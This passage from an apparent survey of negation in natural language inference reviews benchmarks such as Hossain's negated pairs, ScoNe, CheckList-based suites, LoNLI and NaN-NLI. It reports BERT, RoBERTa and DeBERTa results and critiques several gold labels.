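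Later work has reproduced the finding. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) repeated the search on SNLI and again found "nobody" to be the word that turns entailments into contradictions. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) reran the original search in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, with similar results. They then restricted the search to natural-sounding phrases, but only for film reviews, where it produced "irredeemably disgusting garbage". The same restriction on NLI triggers might give hypotheses that people could label.

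### Taking a "not" away

Starting with pairs that already contain "not" avoids some of these difficulties. In *A Multilingual Benchmark for Probing Negation-Awareness with Minimal Pairs*, Hartmann, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2021) searched the English, German, French, Bulgarian and Chinese parts of XNLI, a collection of MultiNLI-style test pairs with translations, for sentences with one negation cue. They deleted the cue, repaired the grammar and relabeled the pair. The original and edited versions form a minimal pair.

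In one pair, the premise "My grandfather was not a nice man" contradicts the hypothesis that he was the nicest guy you'll ever meet. Without the "not", the label becomes neutral, since a nice man need not be the nicest. This negation is important because deleting it changes the label. In another pair, "The rabbis were not impressed by these signs" entails that the rabbis saw the signs. The sentence presupposes this with or without the "not", so the negation is unimportant. In English, 69% of the negations were important.

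Hartmann and colleagues also counted only pairs whose original version the model had labeled correctly, and measured how often it was still right after the deletion. This removes most of the errors unrelated to negation, such as those caused by an unfamiliar word. To check the editing, they compared the probabilities a language model assigned to the sentences before and after, and saw almost no difference, so the new sentences were probably not much stranger than the old ones.

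The model was a multilingual version of BERT, fine-tuned on the English MultiNLI data. Its English results were:

| Label with the negation | Label without it | Still correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | 84.6% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 80.3% |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | 85.3% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76.7% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 72.2% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 70.4% |
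| Contradiction | Neutral | 48.4% |

When deleting "not" should not have changed the label, the model still changed its answer in 15% to 20% of cases. It had got those pairs right partly because of a word that was irrelevant to the label. The model made more errors when the deletion did change the label, especially from contradiction to neutral. In about a third of those pairs it still predicted "contradiction", and in a fifth it predicted "entailment".

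Even these figures slightly overstate how well the model handles negation. If both sentences had a negation and the researchers deleted one, only one sentence in the new pair has a negation, and models tend to treat that mismatch as a sign of contradiction. This affects about 29% of the edited pairs. Without them, the score on entailments that become contradictions drops from 76.7% to 65.0%.

The other four languages were harder, which isn't surprising, since the model had seen no NLI training data in them. When the correct label stayed contradiction, the model kept the right answer in 67% to 80% of pairs, depending on the language, compared with 85% in English. It scored only 41% on the Chinese pairs whose correct label changed from contradiction to entailment. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that a model relies on cue words even more in a language it was not fine-tuned on. Translation errors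 may also have affected the results, although they found and removed many pairs whose gold label was no longer correct after translation.

A drop in accuracy on these minimal pairs is better evidence about negation than a low score on either of the hypothesis tests above, because the rest of the pair stays nearly the same and the model labeled the original correctly. The drop doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the missing "not" or detected it but predicted the wrong label.

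### Negating the main verb

Researchers who delete negations from existing pairs can test only the negations that crowd workers wrote, and models do well on most of those. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) found that RoBERTa scored 88.0% on the negated pairs in MultiNLI's development set and 87.9% on the whole set. They attributed this partly to the many negations in the set that a model can ignore. They also objected that earlier tests had put negation only in the hypothesis and had rewarded models for ignoring it.

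Their own benchmark starts from 1,500 pairs, 500 each from SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE. An annotator negated the main verb of each premise and each hypothesis. Combining the old and new sentences gives three new pairs for each original, or 4,500 in total. Two annotators labeled each new pair separately, and an adjudicator settled disagreements. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 for RTE, 0.81 for SNLI and 0.72 for MultiNLI.

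One SNLI pair produces this set:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Two people are working on computers. | Two people are near the computers. | Entailment |
| Two people are not working on computers. | Two people are near the computers. | Neutral |
| Two people are working on computers. | Two people are not near computers. | Contradiction |
| Two people are not working on computers. | Two people are not near computers. | Neutral |

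These labels follow the logical rules for one-way entailment, since people near computers may not be working on them. In a MultiNLI example, both sentences state that a certain lot had been vacant, so each entails the other. Adding "not" to either sentence alone changes the label to contradiction, while adding it to both keeps the label as entailment.

Some of the new labels look wrong. In one RTE pair, the premise says that Tropical Storm Debby was blamed for several deaths, and the hypothesis is "A tropical storm has caused loss of life." When "not" is added to both sentences, the gold label is entailment. But even if Debby caused no deaths, another storm could have, so the label holds only if the reader assumes that both sentences are about Debby and that a storm not blamed for deaths caused none.

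Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa on the original training data and then tested them on the new pairs. They compared the scores with a majority baseline, which is the score from always answering with the most common label. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Source of the pairs | RoBERTa on original pairs | Majority baseline on new pairs | BERT on new pairs | XLNet on new pairs | RoBERTa on new pairs |
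|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 75.8 | 78.9 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 62.5 |
| SNLI | 91.6 | 56.5 | 44.4 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| MultiNLI | 87.9 | 39.3 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 66.7 |

All three models lose a lot of accuracy, and on RTE and SNLI they do worse than a baseline that ignores the sentences. This comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because the baseline uses the distribution of the new labels, which the models did not have. The models were trained on balanced data, but 56.5% of the new SNLI pairs are neutral because negating a premise usually leaves it unclear whether the hypothesis is true.

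A more useful comparison is with a model that handles everything correctly except "not", which it skips. It would give each new pair its original label and be right only when the added negation was unimportant. Hartmann and colleagues, who reused the MultiNLI part of the benchmark, count 60% of its negations as important. The skipping model would score about 40% there, and RoBERTa scored 66.7%, so RoBERTa clearly made some use of "not". In a sample of the new SNLI pairs, Hossain and colleagues judged 42% of negations unimportant. BERT's 44.4% on SNLI is close to what the skipping model would score, though other mistakes could produce the same number.

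The position of the negation matters at least as much. On the SNLI pairs, RoBERTa scored 63.6% when only the hypothesis was negated, against a baseline of 41.0%. It scored 46.4% when only the premise was negated, against a baseline of 62.0%, and 45.8% when both were negated, against 69.8%. Its overall score fell below the baseline because of the negated premises, which are very rare in the SNLI photo captions it was trained on. On the MultiNLI pairs, RoBERTa beat the baseline in all three variants by 17 to 23 points.

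A low score here can't be attributed to "not" alone either. RoBERTa already got about 12% of the original MultiNLI pairs wrong, and it presumably carries some of those errors into the new versions. Hartmann and colleagues' counting method would remove them. When they applied it to the MultiNLI part, the hardest pairs for multilingual BERT were the ones that had been contradictions before "not" was added. Some of the added negations also don't affect the part of the sentence that decides the label. In one premise, a judge agreed with something but "highly discouraged self-representation", and in the hypothesis he encouraged it. The annotator negated "agreed", so the label is still contradiction, and a model can again answer correctly while ignoring the "not".

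The 2020 training methods don't fully explain the results. A RoBERTa-large model newly fine-tuned for *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) still scored 56.0% on the SNLI part and 69.9% on the MultiNLI part, though it reached 84.7% on RTE.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, used the same four combinations of negated and plain sentences in a more controlled form. Their premises and claims describe short invented events, such as John visiting a place. If both sentences describe the same event, the claim is true when both or neither contain "not", and false when only one does. If the events differ, the claim cannot be determined, with or without a "not". Qwen3-8B, an open-weight generative model, was almost always right when the events matched. But four of the seven models tested scored below 60% when the events differed. So models can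 be worse at telling whether a "not" is relevant to the claim than at working out its effect when it is.

### When a second "not" cancels the first

A sentence can contain several negations, and some of them may not affect the part that decides the label. *ScoNe*, short for Scoped Negation (She, Potts and colleagues, 2023), is a test built around this question of scope.

She and colleagues started from an earlier dataset, MoNLI, made by replacing one noun in SNLI sentences with a more general or more specific one, such as "horse" with "racehorse". When the premise has "horse" and the hypothesis has "racehorse", the label is neutral. Adding "not" to both sentences changes it to entailment, as it did for "animal" and "dog". For each of 1,202 such examples, they wrote six versions with zero, one or two negations. The table shows one set, shortened and lightly reworded. The hypothesis is always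 the premise with "racehorse" in place of "horse".

| Condition | Premise | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| No negation | The cowboy fell off a horse. | Neutral |
| One, not scoped | The cowboy was not afraid until he fell off a horse. | Neutral |
| Two, not scoped | The cowboy, who was not very old, was not proud of falling off a horse. | Neutral |
| Two scoped | There is no way he did not fall off a horse. | Neutral |
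| One scoped | The cowboy did not fall off a horse. | Entailment |
| One scoped, one not | The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important. | Entailment |

In She and colleagues' "two scoped" condition, one negation applies to the word that changes and the other cancels the first, so the sentence amounts to saying that he did fall. In the condition just below it, nothing cancels the single "not", so it reverses the direction of entailment. If the premise has the specific word and the hypothesis the general one, all six labels switch.

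ScoNe uses only two labels, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. A model that is wrong 95% of the time has therefore learned how "horse" relates to "racehorse" but consistently fails to reverse the relation.

She and colleagues tested the smaller DeBERTaV3 after different kinds of fine-tuning. The standard kind used MultiNLI and two other large NLI datasets. The table compares the model's accuracy, in percent, with that of an imaginary model that ignores only negation.

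| Condition | Ignoring every negation | DeBERTa, standard NLI data | DeBERTa, plus Hossain's pairs | DeBERTa, plus MoNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negation | 100 | 82.0 | 91.3 | 96.2 |
| One, not scoped | 100 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 87.5 |
| Two, not scoped | 100 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 99.5 |
| Two scoped | 100 | 91.0 | 70.4 | 8.9 |
| One scoped | 0 | 5.0 | 37.0 | 100.0 |
| One scoped, one not | 0 | 5.0 | 29.0 | 100.0 |

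After standard training, DeBERTa scores close to what a model would get by ignoring negation. It gets 91.0% on the double negation, the most convoluted sentence in the set, because dropping both negations gives the right answer. RoBERTa-large shows the same pattern, with about 97% on four conditions and 3% and 5% on the other two. Its average over the six would be around 66%, which would hide that the models fail almost completely wherever negation changes the answer.

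Extra training on MoNLI, where each negated example has a single negation that applies to the noun, changes DeBERTa's results. The model then reverses the entailment when a "not" applies to the noun and mostly leaves it alone when the "not" is elsewhere. But it scores 8.9% on "two scoped". It seems to have learned that a negation over the noun reverses the relation, but not that a second one undoes the reversal. It can't just be reacting to any "not", since it would then have done badly on the second and third rows too.

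After training on ScoNe's own pairs, both models scored 100% in every condition when tested on nouns that did not appear in the training half. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports similar results for older encoders. After a single pass through the ScoNe training set, standard BERT-large scored between 93.5% and 98.5% across the conditions, and RoBERTa-large between 97.5% and 100%. So the earlier failures came from what the models had learned, not from a limit of the architecture. It is less certain that the models would do as well on other constructions, because the training and test pairs use the same six.

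In January 2023, She and colleagues also gave the test to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that continues a written prompt. Its best overall score was 82%, with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. It scored 89% to 99% on the four conditions where a model can ignore negation and still answer correctly, 69% with one scoped negation, and 43% when there was also an irrelevant negation.

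The researchers then tried a different format, in which the model had to continue 74 sets of unfinished stories. In one set, Glen is a fan of math, is not a fan, or "isn't just a fan" but obsessive, and he finds out that his new school requires calculus. The researchers judged that InstructGPT's continuations fitted the stories 92% of the time without examples and 95% with them. The stories are easier in some ways, since Glen's mood provides more clues than the racehorse example does. Still, a model that continues them correctly is taking "not" and its scope into account, so its low NLI scores seem to come partly from trouble with the question format.

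As She and colleagues acknowledge, ScoNe covers only English, uses "not" for most of its negations, and tests only how negation interacts with more general and more specific words. A model could score 100% on it without having to handle "hardly" or "few".

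## Writing templates with "not" and "but not"

When test makers add "not" to existing sentence pairs, a rare word or long clause that was already there can also cause errors. They can avoid most of these errors by writing very plain sentences from scratch, and templates let them do this in bulk. A template is a sentence pair with slots, as in "{NAME} is not a {PROFESSION}", and a program fills the slots from word lists.

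### The CheckList method

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a general testing method built around templates. The method borrows from software engineering, where testers often check a program by choosing inputs and looking at the outputs, without reading its code. The same approach works for a language model that outsiders can query but not inspect.

Someone who uses CheckList fills in a grid. Each row is a capability, such as vocabulary, negation or the order of events, and each column is one of three kinds of test:

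- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels, all aimed at one behaviour.
- An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer, such as the name of a city.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For instance, adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline should not make a model rate the tweet as more positive.

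Invariance and directional tests don't always need labels, because the tester can simply compare the model's answers before and after the change.

One of the templates is for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. It reads "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The slots take phrases like "didn't" and "can't say I", verbs like "love", and nouns like "food" and "flight". The program fills the slots with every combination of entries, so three lists of ten entries give 1,000 sentences. In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment model got 76.4% of the sentences from this template wrong.

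CheckList helps users extend their word lists by hiding a word in a template and using RoBERTa to suggest replacements. For "I really {mask} the flight", it offers "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", which the user then sorts into positive and negative lists. In a trial with people who build language software, those who had CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as those who didn't, and found almost three times as many bugs.

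The sentiment results also give a good reason to run every negated template alongside an affirmative twin, the same template without the negation. "This aircraft is not private" expresses no opinion, so the right answer is neutral, and BERT got 98.4% of such sentences wrong. But it also got 94.6% of neutral sentences without negation wrong, such as "That is a private aircraft," so its problem was mostly with neutral sentences in general. Microsoft's commercial model got all the sentences without negation right and 40.4% of the negated ones wrong, so its errors probably came from the negation.

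### A test suite for NLI

Tarunesh and colleagues applied CheckList to NLI. They wrote the templates by hand because a pair from an existing dataset often requires several kinds of reasoning at once. They sorted the templates into 17 capabilities, including negation, comparison, counting and time. For each capability, they listed the phenomena to test and then wrote several variants of each, for example by changing the number of people or the order of the sentences.

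The July 2021 version has 194 templates. A program generated 1,000 examples from most of them, for a total of about 184,000. Templates about world knowledge got only 100 each because someone had to collect the facts. LoNLI, by Tarunesh and colleagues, expanded the suite to 363 templates with 1,000 examples each. One author wrote the templates and the others checked them, and the whole suite took about 40 hours to create. Their GitHub release has one file per template and the program that generates the examples, so other researchers can add templates.

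All the examples from one template share a gold label, which the template's writer chose. To check these choices, two annotators labeled five random examples from each template, 970 in the first version and 1,815 in LoNLI. Their agreement was 0.81 both times on a scale that corrects for chance:

κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of examples on which the annotators agreed, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. If both annotators had used the three labels equally often, *p<sub>e</sub>* would be one third, and a κ of 0.81 would mean they agreed on about 87% of the examples.

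These are some of the templates with negation that Tarunesh and colleagues print, lightly simplified:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| {NAME1} but not {NAME2} is {A} {PROFESSION}. | {NAME2} is {A} {PROFESSION}. | Contradiction |
| {NAME1} and {NAME2} are from {COUNTRY1} and {COUNTRY2} respectively. | {NAME1} is not from {COUNTRY2}. | Entailment |
| {NAME1} and {NAME2} are from {COUNTRY1} and {COUNTRY2} respectively. | {NAME1} is not from {COUNTRY1}. | Contradiction |
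| {NAME1} asked {NAME2} for {N1} dollars. {NAME2} had {N2 < N1} dollars. | {NAME2} did not have {N1} dollars. | Entailment |
| {NAME} {VERBS} {OBJECT}. | {NAME} {NEGATION ADVERB} {VERB} {OBJECT}. | Contradiction |

The slot {A} prevents a common mistake, leaving out the article. Some hypotheses in the July 2021 version had no article, as in "Rudolf is minister", and in LoNLI the program puts "a" or "an" in this slot. The last template still produces ungrammatical sentences such as "Alison rarely help the stranger", because the verb after the adverb slot has no ending. If a model does badly on these sentences, the grammar error could be partly responsible, because it comes right after the word being tested.

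### "Respectively" with and without "not"

The sentence "Margaret and Robert are from America and Russia respectively" links each name to the country in the same position. A model should therefore accept the hypothesis "Margaret is from America" and reject "Margaret is from Russia". Adding "not" to both hypotheses should swap the two answers.

The July 2021 version has a template for each of the four cases. The table gives examples that all use the same premise, along with the percentage accuracy that Tarunesh and colleagues measured on each template.

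| Hypothesis | Gold label | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret is from America. | Entailment | 57.1 | 59.2 | 100 |
| Margaret is from Russia. | Contradiction | 46.0 | 39.3 | 49.5 |
| Margaret is not from Russia. | Entailment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Margaret is not from America. | Contradiction | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All the models scored 0% on one of the two templates with "not" and 100% on the other, which averages to 50%. The separate scores rule out both partial understanding of "not" and guessing, which would average 33% with three labels.

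They also show that the models don't skip "not". A model that matched names to countries correctly but skipped "not" would give each hypothesis the label it had without the word. Both labels would be wrong, so it would score 0% on both templates. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not" would score 0% and 100%, as all three models did.

When the hypotheses didn't contain "not", BERT and DistilBERT could barely tell the true one from the false one. BERT accepted the true one 57.1% of the time and failed to reject the false one 54% of the time. RoBERTa accepted every true one and rejected about half of the false ones, so it could partly tell who came from where. This ability made no difference to its answers once the hypothesis contained "not".

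RoBERTa's 49.5% is also an average that hides a difference between two kinds of false hypothesis in the template, one giving the first person the second country and one giving the second person the first country. Tarunesh and colleagues report the two kinds separately in LoNLI and add results for the large version of DeBERTa. The table uses the premise "Katherine and Daniel are from Libya and India respectively."

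| Hypothesis | Gold label | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katherine is from India. | Contradiction | 90.7 | 63.3 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| Daniel is from Libya. | Contradiction | 0.1 | 10.7 | 1.4 | 24.6 |
| Katherine is not from India. | Entailment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two affirmative rows average 48% for RoBERTa and 45% for BERT, close to their scores on the mixed template. The models are good at rejecting one kind of false claim and almost always miss the other. A likely reason is that the premise contains the unbroken string "Daniel are from Libya" but no similar string for Katherine and India.

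The last row is the most damaging for DeBERTa. It rejected hypotheses like "Katherine is from India" 99.5% of the time, so it had apparently inferred that Katherine was not from India. Yet it never accepted the negated versions, like "Katherine is not from India". Tarunesh and colleagues report that adding "not" moves all the models' answers towards "contradiction", but a premise can't contradict both a sentence and its denial. Without the affirmative hypotheses, the 0% could mean that DeBERTa can't interpret "respectively".

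The gold labels are correct only if nobody comes from two countries. Strictly, Katherine could be from both Libya and India, which would make "Katherine is not from India" neutral. But the models' answer, "contradiction", is wrong either way.

### "But not" in the premise

"Janet, but not Stephen, is a dancer" contradicts "Stephen is a dancer". The "not" is in the premise, and the hypothesis has none. A model that answered "contradiction" whenever either sentence contained "not" would score 100%, but in July 2021 BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa all got less than 20% of the examples right. The habit that explains the "respectively" scores, where the models predict contradictions that aren't there, therefore does not extend to a "not" in the premise.

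The LoNLI version drops the commas, as in "Frances but not Jerry is a designer." RoBERTa scored 19.2% on it, BERT 22.5%, DistilBERT 31.7% and DeBERTa 82.6%. Tarunesh and colleagues write that all the models fail on this template, but DeBERTa's score is above the 80% they count as a pass. So DeBERTa handles "but not" most of the time, even though it scored 0% on "Katherine is not from India".

Tarunesh and colleagues then tested how BERT's accuracy on the template varies with the profession. For each of 16 professions, they generated 100 examples with two male names and 100 with two female names. These are BERT's scores, in percent, for ten of the professions.

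| Profession | Male names | Female names |
|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0 | 1 |
| poet | 0 | 4 |
| politician | 2 | 35 |
| dancer | 9 | 12 |
| accountant | 12 | 35 |
| author | 33 | 45 |
| singer | 49 | 77 |
| teacher | 62 | 63 |
| doctor | 80 | 77 |
| professor | 92 | 83 |

(The original table prints 0.9 for dancers with male names, but the text gives 9%, which also fits the order of the rows.)

The profession has no bearing on the label, so in CheckList's terms BERT fails an invariance test.

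The result also means that the choice of words can determine a test's conclusion, even when the words look ordinary. With male names, BERT would score 78% on a test that used only "teacher", "doctor" and "professor", and the test's makers might conclude that it mostly understands "but not". It would score 1% if the test used only "engineer", "poet" and "writer".

Names affect accuracy less than professions do, but for some professions they matter a lot. BERT was right on 2% of the politician examples with male names and 35% of those with female names. Each percentage comes from 100 examples, so that gap is very unlikely to be chance, while the gap between 80% and 77% for doctors could easily be.

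Word choice also affects accuracy on templates without negation. In one such template, the premise has the form "Emily is poor. Nancy is poorer" and the hypothesis is "Nancy is poorer than Emily". BERT scored 56.3% on the whole template, but with male names it scored 0% when the adjective was "big" and 100% when it was "creepy". Some of the unevenness on "but not" is therefore probably unrelated to negation. Uneven results are also common, as BERT's accuracy was between 20% and 80% on 58 of the 194 templates.

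Unevenness like this makes a model hard to predict. Tarunesh and colleagues recruited ten people who had competed in the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest in solving language puzzles, and had them guess BERT's label on 125 examples from 25 templates. For each example, the participants saw five similar pairs from other templates, along with BERT's answers and the words that most influenced those answers. On average, they guessed 61.4 labels correctly, just under half. They did 12.5% better with RoBERTa, whose answers varied less within a template.

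### Completing the set

Tarunesh and colleagues give one hypothesis for the "but not" premise. Adding a third name, Paul, which is not in the premise, makes a set of six hypotheses, two for each label. The last two columns show the answers of two imaginary models that understand everything else in the sentences. Wrong answers are in italics.

| Hypothesis for "Janet, but not Stephen, is a dancer" | Gold label | Model that skips every "not" | Model that answers "contradiction" to any hypothesis with "not" |
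|---|---|---|---|
| Janet is a dancer. | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| Stephen is a dancer. | Contradiction | *Entailment* | Contradiction |
| Paul is a dancer. | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Janet is not a dancer. | Contradiction | *Entailment* | Contradiction |
| Stephen is not a dancer. | Entailment | Entailment | *Contradiction* |
| Paul is not a dancer. | Neutral | Neutral | *Contradiction* |

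Both imaginary models get four of the six right, so only the separate rows show the difference between them. The model that skips "not" makes mistakes on the row that Tarunesh and colleagues used, but the other model gets full marks there. A model that always gives the same answer would score 33% on the set, whichever label it chose.

The two rows about Paul are useful because template suites have few neutral examples. LoNLI has roughly equal numbers of entailment and contradiction examples but few neutral ones, which Tarunesh and colleagues found hard to generate automatically. They also checked that the word "not" did not predict the label, and examples with "not" had roughly the same mix of labels as the whole suite. That stops a model from scoring well across the suite by reacting to the word, but a model could still do so on a single template, where all 1,000 examples have the same label.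 The labels therefore have to be balanced among templates that share a premise.

The premise also needs an affirmative version, such as "Janet and Stephen are both dancers." If BERT rejects "Stephen is a dancer" after the "but not" premise and accepts it after this one, it is using the negation. The suite has a similar template, with the premise "Kevin is a politician and Steve is too" and the hypothesis "Steve is a politician". It belongs to a group of eight templates on which the three models averaged 90% to 100%, so they can probably infer a claim about the second person when there is no negation. But the correct label is entailment, so a model that accepts any claim about the second person would also pass.

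Long word lists help only if they are long in every slot. BERT's answer depends heavily on the profession, so its average score of 24% over the 16 professions with male names has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points if the professions are treated as the sample. Treating the template's 1,000 examples as independent would give a standard error of only about 1.4 points. Adding more professions would reduce the 7.5-point error, but adding more names would hardly change it. It also makes sense to report the score for each word, or at least the highest and lowest, next to the average.

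Longer lists, however, bring more words that don't fit. The list of professions includes "businessman", which is odd in a sentence about two women. It also includes both "writer" and "author", which is harmless in the "but not" template because that template has only one profession slot. In other templates in the suite, a man has one profession and a woman another, and the label is contradiction if the hypothesis gives her his profession. If the program chose "writer" and "author", the gold label would be wrong, so such a template needs a rule against pairing words that overlap in meaning.

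Human checks should catch these cases, but five random examples per template are too few. If one word in a list of 20 spoils the label, it appears in about 5% of the examples, so the chance that at least one of the five contains it is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%. Five examples are enough to check the template's logic, which is the same in every example. To check the words, annotators would do better to see each entry in the list once, which means 16 examples for a list of 16 professions.

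## Testing "rarely", "hardly" and "few"

Most test sets add, delete or move "not", and few of their items contain approximate negators such as "rarely", which are almost but not fully negative. Tarunesh and colleagues list "not", "never" and "hardly" as the words covered by LoNLI's negation templates. One template also produces "rarely", but only in the hypothesis and only with the gold label contradiction. A model that answers "contradiction" to any negative-sounding word would get full marks on that template. The label is also debatable, because a premise such as "Alison helps the stranger" leaves open how often she helps.

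*Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) introduces NaN-NLI, a test set for unusual forms of negation. It has one premise with "rarely", paired with four hypotheses. Other researchers have tested "few", which is to amounts roughly what "rarely" is to frequency, or have tested how such words reverse entailment.

### Why these words test more than "not"

A model can get "rarely" wrong in two opposite ways. It may ignore the word and label "Ana rarely cycles to work" as entailing "Ana cycles to work". Or it may treat the word as "never" and label "Ana sometimes cycles to work" a contradiction, which it isn't on any reading of "rarely". A model that tends to answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears may not do so here, since "rarely" contains neither "no" nor "n't".

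These words are also much rarer than "not" in models' fine-tuning data. *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks* (Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard, 2022) reports that "few" appears in only 29 of the roughly 20,000 hypotheses in MultiNLI's development data, while negation of some kind appears in 31% of the pairs. If the training data are similar, a model learns a lot about "not" from fine-tuning but very little about "few", for which it has to rely on pre-training.

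"Rarely", "hardly" and "few" have vague thresholds, which makes them harder for testers as well as models, because a pair with "rarely" may have no single right answer. They also reverse entailment, so knowing that "rarely" is the opposite of "often" isn't enough. "Not" reverses entailment too, and although it is a common word, DeBERTa with standard training almost always missed the reversal on ScoNe.

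### The NaN-NLI test set

Truong and colleagues thought that earlier test sets covered only the easy kinds of negation. They took their classification from a grammar chapter by Geoffrey Pullum and Rodney Huddleston, which makes four distinctions:

| Distinction | Example of the first kind | Example of the second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal or non-verbal: does the cue attach to the verb? | She did not go. | Not one person went. |
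| Analytic or synthetic: does the cue do anything besides negate? | She did not see it. | She saw nothing. ("Nothing" is also the object.) |
| Clausal or sub-clausal: does the cue negate the whole clause? | She did not feel betrayed. | Not for the first time, she felt betrayed. |
| Ordinary or metalinguistic: does the cue deny a claim or correct the wording? | The house is not big. | The house is not big, it is huge. |

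Hossain and colleagues added "not" to main verbs, which almost always produces verbal, analytic and clausal negation. Truong and colleagues concentrated on sub-clausal negation, where a reader has to work out which words the "not" applies to. They left out metalinguistic negation because it is rare.

They put "rarely" and "seldom" in the sub-clausal group, arguing that these words imply something positive. This is questionable, because English speakers say "She rarely goes out, does she?", with the same ending as "She doesn't go out, does she?" The shared ending suggests that "rarely" makes the whole clause negative. The choice matters because it goes with a particular view of the labels.

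Most of the 48 premises are example sentences from the grammar chapter. For each premise, the researchers wrote about five hypotheses by making small edits, such as moving the "not", deleting it, or replacing "rarely" with "never". They kept the wording as close to the premise as they could, so that a model couldn't find the answer by measuring how similar the two sentences are. Of the 258 resulting pairs, 117 are contradictions, 97 are entailments and 44 are neutral.

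Two of the researchers labeled every pair, with an agreement of 0.86 after correcting for chance. They counted a hypothesis as entailed only if a speaker who asserted the premise could not deny the hypothesis, would sound odd doubting it, and would sound redundant adding it.

### What the "rarely" pairs measure

The data file released on Hugging Face has 16 pairs with an approximate negator in the premise, four each for "rarely", "hardly", "seldom" and "little". The gold labels are entailment for eight pairs and contradiction for the other eight, with none neutral. For example, "She rarely goes out these days" is labelled as contradicting "She never goes out these days" and entailing "She goes out these days, but not often."

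Both labels depend on the assumption that someone who rarely goes out sometimes does. But "She rarely goes out, and I'm not sure she goes out at all" sounds natural, so the second hypothesis seems to fail the researchers' own check about doubt. Of the 16 labels, 11 depend on this assumption. The other five, such as the entailment from "seldom" to "not often", hold on any reading. A model that did not make this assumption would answer "neutral" to those 11 pairs and score 31%, even if it got the other five right.

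Every entailed hypothesis contains "often" or "much", and none of the contradicted ones does, so a rule that looked only for those two words would label all 16 pairs correctly without using the premise. The file also never pairs "rarely" with a plain "often", which is the simplest contrast.

These problems limit what the scores can show about "rarely", though the results for the whole set are informative. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of RoBERTa on MultiNLI and reported F1, which for each label combines precision, the share of the model's answers with that label that are right, and recall, the share of the pairs with that label that the model finds:

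F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Gold label | Negated pairs in MultiNLI | MultiNLI pairs with "not" added by Hossain and colleagues | NaN-NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.917 | 0.718 | 0.664 |
| Entailment | 0.834 | 0.656 | 0.648 |
| Neutral | 0.780 | 0.651 | 0.207 |
| All, weighted by frequency | 0.862 | 0.676 | 0.580 |

Most of RoBERTa's errors on NaN-NLI were false entailments. One would expect this from a model that relies on word overlap, since the two sentences in each pair are nearly identical.

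The researchers also tested CueNB, a version of RoBERTa with extra pre-training on text containing negations, which scored 0.605. Further fine-tuning on the pairs from Hossain and colleagues raised RoBERTa to 0.629 and CueNB to 0.624. Even the best model labeled all the hypotheses correctly for only 14 of the 48 premises, though this measure is strict because one doubtful label is enough for a model to fail a premise.

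### Which negations caused errors

The best model, RoBERTa with the further fine-tuning, had very different error rates on different constructions:

| Construction | Example | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" with a quantifier | not all, not one, not often | 55.9% |
| "Not" with a negative adjective or adverb | not inconsiderable | 42.3% |
| Absolute and approximate negators | none, nothing, rarely, hardly | 33.3% |
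| "Not" with a degree expression | not very, not quite | 30.0% |
| "Not" with "even" or "only" | not even Ed | 26.1% |
| "Not" in a clause without a verb | not an accomplished dancer | 7.7% |
| "Not" with a prepositional phrase | not for the first time | 6.7% |
| "Not" in a coordination | but not me | 0% |
| "Not that" | not that you'll need them | 0% |

The third row pools "rarely" with "none" and "nothing", so it doesn't give an error rate for "rarely" alone. A separate score wouldn't help much, since it would cover only four pairs and a single answer would change it by 25 percentage points.

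The zero for coordination is surprising. One of those pairs has the premise "They've invited you and your brother, but not me" and the hypothesis "They've invited me". It has the same form as "Frances but not Jerry is a designer" with "Jerry is a designer", on which a larger RoBERTa scored 19.2%. The extra fine-tuning on negated pairs may explain the difference, but so may the wording, since BERT's results on that template varied greatly with the profession. Neither result alone shows whether RoBERTa can handle "but not".

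The labels probably account for some of the 55.9% in the top row. Truong and colleagues describe "not one" as meaning "none", and they label "Not one person supported the proposal" accordingly. But their data file labels "They had found not one mistake" as entailing that they had found more than one. That label is correct only if "not one" means "not one but several", which a speaker would have to signal with heavy stress. The premise is paired with 16 hypotheses, and a model that took "not one" in its ordinary sense would be marked wrong on most of them.

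In another case, "Not many of them had been damaged" entails that many had not been damaged, yet contradicts "Some of them had not been damaged". These can't both be right, because if many were undamaged, then some were.

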